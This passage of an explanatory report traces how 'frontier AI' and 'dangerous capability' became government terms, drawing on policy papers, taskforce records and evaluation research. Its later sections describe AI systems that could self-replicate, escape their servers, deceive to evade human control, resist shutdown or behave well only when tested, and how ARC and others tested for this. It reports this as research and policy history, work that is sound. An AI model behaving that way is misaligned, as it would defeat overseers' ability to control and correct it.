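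After the two coders had read the documents and settled their disagreements, the team gave the codebook to Claude Sonnet 5, an AI model, as a further check. The model's answers differed from the coders' answers in 145 of 1,080 cases, and the researchers decided that the model's answer was correct in 60 of those. So at least one in 18 of the answers the coders had agreed on was wrong.

Frames are harder to code than definitions because a frame can run through a whole document. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021) analysed 49 AI policy documents published in the European Union and the United States between 2016 and 2018. They chose stand-alone documents that dealt mainly with AI and covered policy in general rather than a single sector. They left out ethics guidelines, which other researchers had already studied. No central database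 of policy documents existed, so the team found them by following policy debates, searching specialist websites and tracing references between documents. Six people then marked relevant passages with NVivo, a program for organising texts, and met regularly to compare their readings.

Ulnicane and colleagues treated a frame as a story about what is wrong and how to fix it. In these documents, the problem was that a few large companies dominated AI. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wrote that most AI development was "in the hands of the 'big five' technology companies". The proposed remedy was a more active state and more public involvement. Governments were supposed to both promote AI and protect people from its risks, which Ulnicane and colleagues read as an attempt to satisfy both sides of the controversy. They also thought the documents contained little about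 familiar difficulties, such as powerful interests capturing the process.

Coders tend to find the themes their codebook names. The documents used the word "governance" loosely and hardly ever defined it, so the team took its categories from academic work on technology policy, including a list of 13 roles that a state can play. These categories made the analysis possible, but they also supplied some of the structure the researchers found. A later study, *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges* (Ulnicane, 2022), examined AI policy documents using two different frames, technology as a source of economic growth and technology as a way to tackle problems such as climate change and disease. Both frames were present, and the documents did not discuss whether they were compatible. The two studies can both be right, but coders whose codebook has no category for catastrophic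 risk would miss that frame, even if they all agreed with one another.

### Citations in policy documents

A citation looks like firmer evidence than a word count, because someone has named the work. Overton, an online index launched in 2019, collects policy documents from governments, think tanks and international organisations and records what they cite. Its software finds text that looks like a reference and searches for a match in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. If it finds one, it records the publication's DOI, a permanent identifying code.

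*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers all 17.5 million documents in Overton as of June 2025. Only 7.7% cited scholarly work, and 10.6% cited another policy document. The share citing scholarly work was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for those from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for those from think tanks. Documents on health and the economy often cited research, while those on politics and law seldom did.

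Some of these gaps come from the method. The software works best on references in Western formats and often misses local literature without DOIs, so Murat and colleagues warn against taking the low figures for Japan and China at face value. AI safety has a similar problem because much of its influential writing first appears as white papers, blog posts and reports, which often have no DOI. Overton can record a citation of such a report only if it has indexed the report itself as a policy document.

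Changes in which documents Overton collects can also look like changes in how often governments cite research. Murat and colleagues found scholarly references less common in recent documents than in older ones, likely in part because Overton has been adding more government documents, which cite little research. *The Selective Use of Physics Knowledge in Policy* (Lee and Yoon, 2026) cites earlier work that found the opposite trend, with the share of policy documents citing academic work rising from under 20% in the mid-1990s to more than 35% by 2020. A figure can't support the claim that governments now rely on research more, or less, unless we know which documents it covers.

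Even a perfect index would understate the influence of research, because officials often use research without citing it. A minister's adviser may read a paper and explain its argument at a meeting, but the published text may not mention it. Murat and colleagues give two possible reasons for the low citation rate among governments: officials use research without citing it, or they make little use of it. The index cannot distinguish the two, so they suggest interviewing policymakers. The gradual influence that Weiss called enlightenment is especially likely to go uncited.

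Officials also cite work that changed nothing, perhaps for completeness or to support a position they already held. Lee and Yoon tried to separate citation from effect. They linked 757 policy documents in Overton to the 1,156 physics papers those documents cited. They called a paper's citations in policy documents "visibility", and measured "influence" by how often other policy documents later cited the document that had used the paper.

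Interdisciplinary physics made up 5.5% of published papers but 19.8% of what policy documents cited, after weighting for documents with long reference lists. Yet documents that cited it were no more influential than others. Documents citing geophysics and astronomy received about 24% more citations, perhaps because climate change is politically important. The number of physics papers a document cited made no detectable difference to its influence. Lee and Yoon measured influence by counting citations, which may not reflect whether a document led to a law or other government action.

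### Shared wording

Copied text can show that one document drew on another without citing it. A program can divide each document into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and list the runs that appear in more than one document. Short runs often match by accident or because both documents name the same law, which rarely happens with long runs.

Copying was common in the advice on AI in schools that Memon and colleagues studied. More than half of American states have published such advice since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, each through its own education department. The researchers traced 5,351 references in these documents and found that 78% of the documents cited TeachAI, a nonprofit organisation that publishes model guidance. Some states had reproduced TeachAI's text almost word for word. The states' priorities showed no relationship to their populations, resources or party politics. A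 weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed with only 36 documents, but the copying suggests that a template explains some of the similarity between them.

Two documents can share wording because both borrowed from a third, though this is often mistaken for one borrowing from the other. Two states that had each copied TeachAI would share long passages even if neither had seen the other's guidance. Publication dates can rule out some routes, since a department cannot have copied a text that did not yet exist, but a draft may have circulated privately before publication. Acknowledgements are better evidence. Memon and colleagues counted 61 citations of other states and distinguished citations that credited a state for specific material from those that only listed a document as a resource. Wisconsin, for example, described some of its material as "borrowed from" Washington.

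Copying is good evidence that the drafters had the source or another copy of it. It is weaker evidence that they believed the text, because an official with a deadline may copy a paragraph to save time. The guidance was also non-binding, so even exact copying does not show whether any school changed what it did.

### Comparing meaning with language models

Drafters who take an idea usually put it in their own words, so a search for shared text misses it. Language models can help by converting each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as directions in space: cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). A value of 1 means the lists point the same way, and values near 0 mean the passages have little in common.

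*Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) applies this to citations, scoring how similar each cited article is to the document that cites it. It compares 11 language models with the TF-IDF weighting described above. A low score can reveal a citation that has little to do with the document's subject. A high score means the two texts cover similar subjects, which would also be true of an article that an official added at the last minute.

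In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues used the method to look for links that citations don't show. They downloaded 766,437 documents from the websites of 4,230 lobby groups, kept the English ones, and trained a program to pick out position papers, in which a group sets out what it wants from lawmakers. In a test on 200 documents, 95% of those the program picked were position papers, but it found only 39% of the position papers in the sample. This filtering left 48,970 papers, which the team compared with 51,432 speeches from the parliament's 2014–2019 term. Language models translated the speeches into English where necessary and summarised both sets of texts.

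No list of true links between lobby groups and politicians existed, so the team tested the method on pairs who had retweeted each other and on records of meetings. Its best version had an AUC of 0.77, which means it would rank a linked pair above an unlinked pair 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is useful for finding broad patterns but risky for accusing anyone. The team found Twitter accounts for 666 politicians and 1,676 lobby groups, or about 1.1 million possible pairs, of which only 8,754 had a retweet link. Suppose a researcher chose a cut-off that caught 70% of the linked pairs and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.77 allows. The list would contain about 6,000 linked pairs and 330,000 unlinked ones. Some of the unlinked pairs might have similar views, but the list would be nearly useless for identifying who had been in contact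 with whom. Suresh and colleagues published results only for groups of politicians and lobbies, partly to avoid damaging reputations with false matches. They also say that similar views do not prove influence. A politician and a lobby group may have agreed before either heard of the other.

Embeddings also capture a text's subject better than its position on that subject. "Frontier models should need a licence" and "frontier models should not need a licence" can get very similar lists of numbers. To address this, Suresh and colleagues also tested for entailment, which is whether one statement follows from another.

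Some policymakers and analysts now ask a commercial language model to score a bill directly instead of using embeddings. Carvão and colleagues warn that the answers vary with the model and the wording of the request. A researcher tracking a concept over several years could therefore record a change that came from a software update. Scoring all the documents again with one fixed model and one set of instructions avoids that error, though the model may still consistently misread older texts.

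### One sentence in two speeches

Direct quotation avoids most of these problems, since anyone can compare the words. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The statement did not propose a law, an institution or any other policy.

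Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in London on 26 October, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. The sentence's 22 words are identical in both official texts and the press release. Neither named the Center for AI Safety. Von der Leyen attributed the warning to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", and Sunak to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts.

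The quotations show that the sentence had reached von der Leyen's office within 106 days and Sunak's within 149. Both offices also knew roughly who had signed it. News reports had printed the whole sentence, so the quotations do not show that anyone in either office had dealt with the Center or read its other work. Sunak's speechwriters could have taken it from von der Leyen's address.

The methods above would give different results for these two speeches. A word count would find "extinction" in both and count both uses the same way. A search for shared wording would match the speeches to each other, and a search for the Center's name would find nothing. Only a reader would notice how differently the two leaders presented the risk. Von der Leyen used the quotation as an example of "very real threats" without expressing doubt. Sunak called the loss of control over AI an unlikely but extreme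 case, said that people did not need to lose sleep over it, and noted that some experts think it will never happen.

They also drew different conclusions about law. Von der Leyen asked the parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The same sentence accompanied both a call for legislation and an argument for waiting, so it cannot explain either position on its own.

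Some policies came before the statement, so it cannot have prompted them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement. Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that by the time of the speech, the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text, with the next round due on 2 October. The warning may have affected what negotiators changed that autumn, but von der Leyen asked only for speed. The £100 million for a British taskforce, which Sunak mentioned as proof that the government was acting, dated from April 2023, a month before the statement.

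Other plans in the speeches did come later. Both leaders proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change, an idea that does not appear in the statement. Sunak also announced the AI Safety Institute. The case for influence is stronger here, because Sunak gave the warning as a reason, arguing that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warn of such risks. But this is still a public justification, and a politician who had already decided to set up an institute would have found the same quotation just as useful. Earlier drafts of the speech, or minutes recording when and why officials first proposed the institute, would be much better evidence.

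## How did "frontier AI" become a government term?

People wrote about "frontier AI" for years before the phrase was associated with danger. Shortly before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who writes the blog Making Science Public, searched for early uses in the Oxford English Dictionary, the news database Nexis, and the academic index Scopus. The dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it defined the adjective "frontier" as cutting-edge or pioneering, with a 1955 example about guided missiles.

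A Nexis search returned hundreds of irrelevant articles that called AI the next or final frontier. The first relevant uses were from 2018, and several came from Chinese sources, such as the science minister's remark in *China Daily*. In April 2018, *CIO Magazine* reported that China was "leading the way on frontier AI research such as deep learning". Scopus had nine articles containing "frontier AI" and three containing "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest in each set was by Chinese researchers in 2019, one on medicine and the other on finance. The medical article recognized risks in the technology and called for ethical rules, but it used "frontier" only to mean advanced.

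Nerlich's search cannot show when AI safety researchers started using the phrase. News and journal databases leave out most company blogs and think-tank reports, and Nerlich's account skips the years between 2019 and 2023.

### The July 2023 paper

The earliest definition Nerlich found that mentions danger comes from the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, published on 6 July 2023. It credits three of its 24 authors with significant contributions that included writing and research: Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. Seven of the 24 listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and an eighth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. According to a note in the paper, the authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

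Anderljung and colleagues applied the term to highly capable foundation models that "could possess" abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed, such as risk assessments, apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They thought the models then on the market did not yet seem to pose such severe risks, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

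The definition left out narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, because more targeted laws could deal with those. Anderljung and colleagues also avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI", which the EU was already using in its legislation. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation, and suggested that regulators could start with models trained using very large amounts of computation.

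Under this definition, a state-of-the-art model that could not cause serious harm is not frontier AI. The claim that frontier AI could be dangerous is therefore true by definition, and the factual question is which models, if any, qualify.

The term reached Washington within two weeks. On 20 July the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended policies for "frontier" systems to the White House science office in its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023). Two of the paper's authors belonged to CNAS, a think tank.

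President Biden's order of 30 October used a different term, but its list of dangers is close to the paper's. The order, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, refers to evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The paper uses the phrase "through means of deception and obfuscation". This phrase appears in the paper's November 2023 revision, which came out after the order, so which text might have borrowed from the other depends on whether the July version already had it.

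### The companies' definition

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for promoting safe development and sharing information with governments. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined a frontier model as a large-scale model that can do many kinds of task and would "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition did not mention danger, although the companies said a good deal about safety elsewhere in the announcement.

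The definition also determined who could join the Forum, since members had to develop and deploy frontier models. Under the July paper's definition, every applicant would have had to declare that its own products might severely threaten the public. Read literally, the companies' definition covers no existing model, because none can exceed the most advanced existing models. The companies presumably meant the newest models they were building.

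The Forum also planned to share knowledge with policymakers. *Fortune* reported the launch under a headline that called the Forum possibly the "first true A.I. lobby" and continued, "Up next: Lawmakers write the rules" (Confino, 2023).

### Two British definitions in one month

The British taskforce's original purpose was broader than its later name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, suggests. In June 2023, the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, expected it to keep Britain at the forefront of using AI to "deliver growth and future-proof our economy", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government renamed it on 7 September, and the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) attributed the change to "potentially significant frontier risks", such as AI that makes cyberattacks or biological threats worse. The taskforce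 kept its economic aims, and twelve days later ministers told UK Parliament that it would also find uses for frontier models in the public sector.

The announcement of the new name included a definition, quoted in UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). Like the July paper's definition, it begins with "highly capable foundation models". The rest follows GovAI's summary of the paper, with slightly different wording. Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager had published that summary, a post also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, on 10 July.

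| Paper's abstract, 6 July | GovAI's post, 10 July | British government, 7 September |
|---|---|---|
| "could possess" | "could have" | "could have" |
| "pose severe risks to" | "severely threaten" | "severely threaten" |
| "public safety" | "public safety and global security" | "public safety and global security" |

The government's definition matches the post for 20 words in a row, including the comma, and follows the post wherever the post differs from the abstract. Such a long match is very unlikely to be an accident, so the drafters had either the post or another text with the same wording, such as an unpublished memo. The last row is weaker evidence than the others, because the paper's November revision also mentions global security in its introduction, and the July text may have too.

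They could have got it in several ways. In its *Annual Report 2023*, GovAI said it had given "extensive advice to UK policymakers", written memos for them and seconded people to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the taskforce. GovAI has an incentive to advertise its influence, but other records show similar contacts. Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, advising on AI regulation, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Anderljung for its podcast. Schuett had also advised the British government on AI regulation before joining GovAI, according to the biographical note in Schuett and Williams's *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800 1*. The post also raised the question of how the proposed rules would fit with "the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce", which adopted the post's definition two months later.

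None of this shows why the government wanted the definition. Ministers may have read the argument and accepted it, or a press officer may have needed a sentence to explain the new name and found one in a memo. If someone on secondment from GovAI drafted the announcement, the match would show what that person thought but very little about what ministers thought.

Officials replaced the wording within three weeks. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and said the definition "builds on" those used by "civil society and corporate actors".

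The Frontier Model Forum was probably one of the corporate actors. Its definition and the government's both include the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and both compare the models with the most advanced ones of the day. The shared phrases are short and fairly ordinary, so they would be weak evidence without the government's acknowledgement. The government also added "match or", which solved the problem that the Forum's definition had with existing models.

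The new definition did not mention danger. The government still organised the summit around dangerous capabilities, but it now treated danger as a possible property of frontier AI, not part of the definition. The summit also covered some narrow systems that might be dangerous, which the July paper's definition had excluded. In October GO-Science, the British government's science office, used the new definition in its paper on future risks and stated separately that "these systems can exhibit dangerous capabilities". Evidence could count for or against that statement, which the earlier definition had made automatically true.

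### Who advised and joined the taskforce

The first progress report and the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), published on 30 October, name the main advisers and recruits.

| Person | Role in the taskforce | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology entrepreneur |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First; the prime minister's representative for the summit |
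| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | AI scientist at the Université de Montréal |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center; earlier led a team at OpenAI |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Matt Collins | Advisory board | Deputy national security adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Advisory board | Chief scientific adviser for national security; former venture capitalist |
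| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | General practitioner and leader of medical colleges |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | The prime minister's private office |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford |
| David Krueger | Helped to plan the research | University of Cambridge |
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Secondees | Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit |
| Jade Leung | Recruit announced in October | OpenAI |
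| Rumman Chowdhury | Recruit announced in October | Humane Intelligence; earlier led an AI ethics team at Twitter |

Other researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Hogarth wrote that the department had only one frontier AI researcher in June, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. He credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on AI safety. By October the taskforce's researchers had 150 years of experience between them.

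Some of these people connect the taskforce to the July paper. Leung was one of the paper's main contributors and had helped to found GovAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. But the taskforce announced Leung's arrival on 30 October, after the government had published both definitions, so Leung could not have brought in the September wording as a member of staff. Siddarth, another co-author, could have done so, because the taskforce announced Siddarth's secondment on the same day as the new name. However, the announcement described the secondment as a way to develop social evaluations of models and did not connect it with the definition.

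Bengio is a better-documented link, though to the paper and not to GovAI's rewording. GovAI lists his US Senate testimony of 26 July 2023 among those that cited the paper, so at least one member of the advisory board knew the argument six weeks before the government announced the board. The Independent noted at the time that Bengio had already called for AI regulation, which makes him a plausible person to have carried the idea from research into government. This evidence doesn't show whether the board had any say in the new name.

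On 12 September, five days after the renaming, Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, published as *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Hogarth said that the computing resources given to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and might grow by up to another factor of a million in the next. Asked whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, Hogarth chose underhyped. Anyone who believes this has good reason to concentrate on the most advanced models, regardless of what GovAI had written. But Hogarth gave this evidence in public and after the decision, so it is weaker than a private note from August would be.

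### Who coined the term?

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, who thought the industry had set the summit's agenda, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for the source. The first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", though he understood that people had used the term earlier. This exchange prompted Nerlich's search.

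Anderljung and Anton Korinek, who also co-wrote the paper, gave a third account in January 2024. In an article also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, published on the law and national security website Lawfare, they wrote that "we introduced the term" in the white paper.

*China Daily* and *CIO Magazine* both printed "frontier AI" in 2018, so neither Stilgoe's claim nor Anderljung and Korinek's can be right about the origin of the words themselves. The July paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, is the best candidate so far for the first text to define frontier AI by its dangers. OpenAI had more to do with the paper than Ó hÉigeartaigh's count of co-authors suggests, because two of the three main contributors worked there and OpenAI published the paper on its own website the day it came out. But it was not a company document, and most of its authors had no connection with OpenAI. OpenAI's staff may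 have used the term in this sense before July, which would support Stilgoe, but Nerlich did not find an example.

Whether a company or academics invented the term matters less than the argument implied. A term from either source can describe a real problem and also benefit companies.

### Complaints about the term

Stilgoe's larger complaint was that the word directed attention to imaginary risks and away from people's actual hopes and fears. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI whom Nerlich quotes, argued that systems already used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance had proved inaccurate and prejudiced, and that worrying about risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that critics also called for the summit to go beyond frontier AI. Stilgoe and others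 planned a fringe event on issues including policing, workers' rights and AI's climate impact.

Anderljung and colleagues had already written in July that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that rules for frontier AI should be one part of a broader set of policies. This answers the charge that they thought present harms unimportant. It is a weaker response to Stilgoe, who objected to how governments were spending their limited time, and the British government did devote its first international AI safety summit to frontier AI.

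Another complaint was that the term helped large AI companies. At the Lords hearing, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, said that big technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed to avoid disruption. He warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, but accepted that there were also serious security arguments for closed models. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which favoured openly released models, told the committee that concentrating on ever-larger models overlooked a wave of innovation by independent developers and small firms.

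GovAI's post acknowledged that company co-authors would make readers suspect bias, and called that suspicion "healthy". The post predicted that rules for frontier AI would apply only to a handful of rich companies and leave most developers alone. The paper called self-regulation insufficient and discussed requiring licences, which is not obviously what those companies would want. But a licensing requirement can be prohibitive for small companies hoping to catch up, even if it is only a nuisance to large ones. Anderljung and Korinek conceded in 2024 that heavier burdens might concentrate the market, and recommended subsidising smaller developers and using antitrust powers.

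The taskforce's membership gives the critics only limited support. Of the posts listed for its seven advisory board members, none was at an AI developer and three were in national security. Hogarth argued that the government needed its own testing so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework". But ministers told the UK Parliament that industry collaboration "forms the backbone" of the British approach, and the taskforce depended on companies' voluntary promises of access to their models. The taskforce did give social harms some attention, planning summit demonstrations on societal harm as well as misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

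### From dangerous models to the most capable ones

Later documents have mostly kept the term without the danger clause. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing generative AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines frontier models as the foundation models that "are the most capable", whether or not they could threaten the public. It lists eight examples, five from American companies and three from Chinese ones.

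Bommasani and colleagues expected "transformative benefits" in fields from agriculture to medicine, but warned that without safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. Anderljung, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who had co-written the July 2023 paper, reviewed a draft. This does not mean they approved the new definition, but it shows that California's experts had access to people who knew the earlier one.

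The critics' problem remained after danger was dropped from the definition. The California report leaves out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, both of which had worried people at the time of the British summit. The report explains that it concentrates on frontier models, in line with its understanding of Newsom's request. A government that focuses on the most advanced models will tend to postpone such matters.

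The European Union now uses "frontier" for a level of AI capability it wants to catch up with. The OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes a European Commission programme that coordinates research funding and supercomputers so that Europe can develop highly capable models of its own and rely less on foreign ones. The programme includes safety testing, but its main purpose is competitiveness. This use of "frontier" is closer to what China's science minister meant in 2018 than to what GovAI meant in 2023. However, the summary is by an OECD analyst, and the emphasis may differ in the Commission's own documents.

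The broad meaning is now common outside government too. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, defined frontier models as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. Sexton wanted rules that manage their risks and preserve "a competitive development edge against China". Sexton also described the EU AI Act as a law for "frontier AI developers", a term the act itself does not use.

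## How did "dangerous capability" become something governments test for?

The British government left danger out of its second definition of frontier AI, but it still needed a way to tell which models were dangerous. It used the concept of a "dangerous capability", an ability that could cause severe harm. Testers can look for such an ability in a particular model, which gave governments something to measure.

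*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest early account. Google DeepMind (2023) announced it on 25 May, and ten of its 21 authors worked at DeepMind and three at OpenAI or Anthropic. The paper also loosely defined "the frontier" as models that were close to or beyond the most capable existing ones and differed from others in scale, design or abilities. This definition came six weeks before the July paper that defined frontier AI by its dangers, and it is closer than the July definition to the one the British government settled on.

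### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues counted a risk as "extreme" if it could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe political disruption such as a war between states. They listed nine capabilities that could contribute to such harm, without claiming that the list was complete. Most, such as hacking, persuasion and help with obtaining weapons, would be useful for attacking or influencing people. A few would matter mainly if a model were working against its operators. A model with "situational awareness" can identify itself as a model and tell a test from real use. A model capable of "self-proliferation" could escape the computer it runs on, earn money, rent computing power and run other AI systems.

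The paper separates these capabilities from a model's propensity to use them harmfully, which it proposes to measure with "alignment evaluations". To test a model's capability to lie, evaluators would instruct it to deceive someone and measure how often it succeeded. To test its alignment, they would put it in a situation where a lie would help it, give no instruction to lie, and record what it did. DeepMind's game "Make-me-say" is a capability test in which the model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word. A high score shows that the model can manipulate people, but not that it would do so unprompted.

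Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be harder, because the tester has to show that a model behaves well across a wide range of situations. A model may state that it doesn't object to being shut down and still try to prevent it when it has a real chance. A model with situational awareness might behave well only during tests. As a cautious rule of thumb, they therefore suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous when its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued the wrong goals.

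A capability test can prove that a model has an ability, but it can't reliably show that the model lacks one, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance.

### Tests before the paper

Companies were already running such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) included weapons proliferation and "risky emergent behaviors" among the safety challenges it examined. More than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security tried to make the model misbehave, according to *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field. OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4 could give "proliferators", a term from arms control, the information they needed to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological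 or chemical weapons.

The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could replicate on their own, a capability that arms control does not cover. Beth Barnes led the team, which is now a separate organisation called METR. It published an account of the tests, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, on 17 March 2023. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes's interviewer described the team's focus as models that might try to seize power on their own.

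ARC Evals, as the team was then called, explained the procedure on an early web page. The researchers gave a model tools for running code and controlling a browser, set it a task such as installing a language model on a server, and repeatedly asked it for its next action. They carried out safe actions and simulated harmful ones. If the model wrote an email, for example, a researcher received it and replied in place of the intended recipient. Even the best public models failed at fairly basic steps, though the team warned that its tests were not yet robust.

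The phrase was in use by February 2023, when Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung organised a one-day workshop on "dangerous capabilities evaluations". The worries behind it are older. Shevlane and colleagues cite 2016 research on AI systems that resist being shut down and 2018 research on malicious uses of AI. *GPT-4 Technical Report* traces self-replication to the Morris worm, a program that spread across computer networks in 1988.

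As far as these records show, no single author had the idea first. ARC and OpenAI were testing for dangerous capabilities before Shevlane and colleagues published their paper on how to do it, and Leung and ARC's Paul Christiano were among those colleagues. The paper mainly contributed a single list covering both human misuse and loss of control, and an explanation of how governments could use the test results.

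### The British discussion paper

On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a discussion paper called *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. In its section on loss of control, the paper says that an AI system would need both the "disposition" to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed despite countermeasures. This is the distinction between propensity and capability in slightly different words.

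The discussion paper then names three capabilities that current models showed early signs of: manipulation, cyber offence, and "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the last phrase, which it used for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues belonged to the team that had tested GPT-4. The discussion paper cites their study and reports some of its less alarming results, including that agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could not reliably list the top ten BBC news articles. The government concluded that no current system could replicate and adapt by itself.

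The discussion paper is less closely linked to Shevlane and colleagues. It cites them only for the point that models may fail in situations that earlier tests did not cover. But it also gives "political strategy, weapons design, or self-improvement" as areas where future systems might surpass human experts and so threaten human control. Political strategy is one of the nine capabilities in the May paper, and it is an unusual item to list among the risks of a technology. Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the May paper, were on the eight-member panel that reviewed the discussion paper. Another reviewer, William Isaac, had commented on a draft of the May paper.

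This is good evidence that the research reached the people writing the document. It does not show how much they relied on that research, because they also had sources that outsiders cannot read. The UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* mentions "intelligence assessments". The passages on weapons and cyberattacks could draw as much on those assessments as on any research paper.

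The science office's annex, published the same day, comes closer to stating where its list came from. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) lists five capabilities "highlighted to us" as making an existential risk more likely: autonomy, evading shutdown or oversight, cooperating with other capable AI systems, situational awareness and self-improvement. The more than 50 experts consulted included Lewis Ho and Shahar Avin, who had also co-written the May paper. Shevlane and colleagues had treated collusion between AI systems as a matter of propensity, but the annex counts the ability to cooperate as a capability.

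### The list in Biden's order

President Biden signed his order five days later. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. The order's three examples of such tasks cover only part of the May paper's list.

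| Capability in the research | Biden's order | Older source in arms control or national security |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons acquisition | Kept, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes: treaties and export controls |
| Cyber-offense | Kept, as automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Yes: defence against hackers and hostile states |
| Deception | Kept, as a means of evading human control | Only for deception by people |
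| Self-proliferation | Not named, though a model that escaped by deception would fit | Partly: computer worms |
| Situational awareness | Dropped | No: pilots and soldiers use the term in another sense |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Dropped | Yes: propaganda and influence operations |
| Political strategy | Dropped | Only as a human skill |
| Long-horizon planning | Dropped | Only as a human skill |
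| AI development | Dropped | No |
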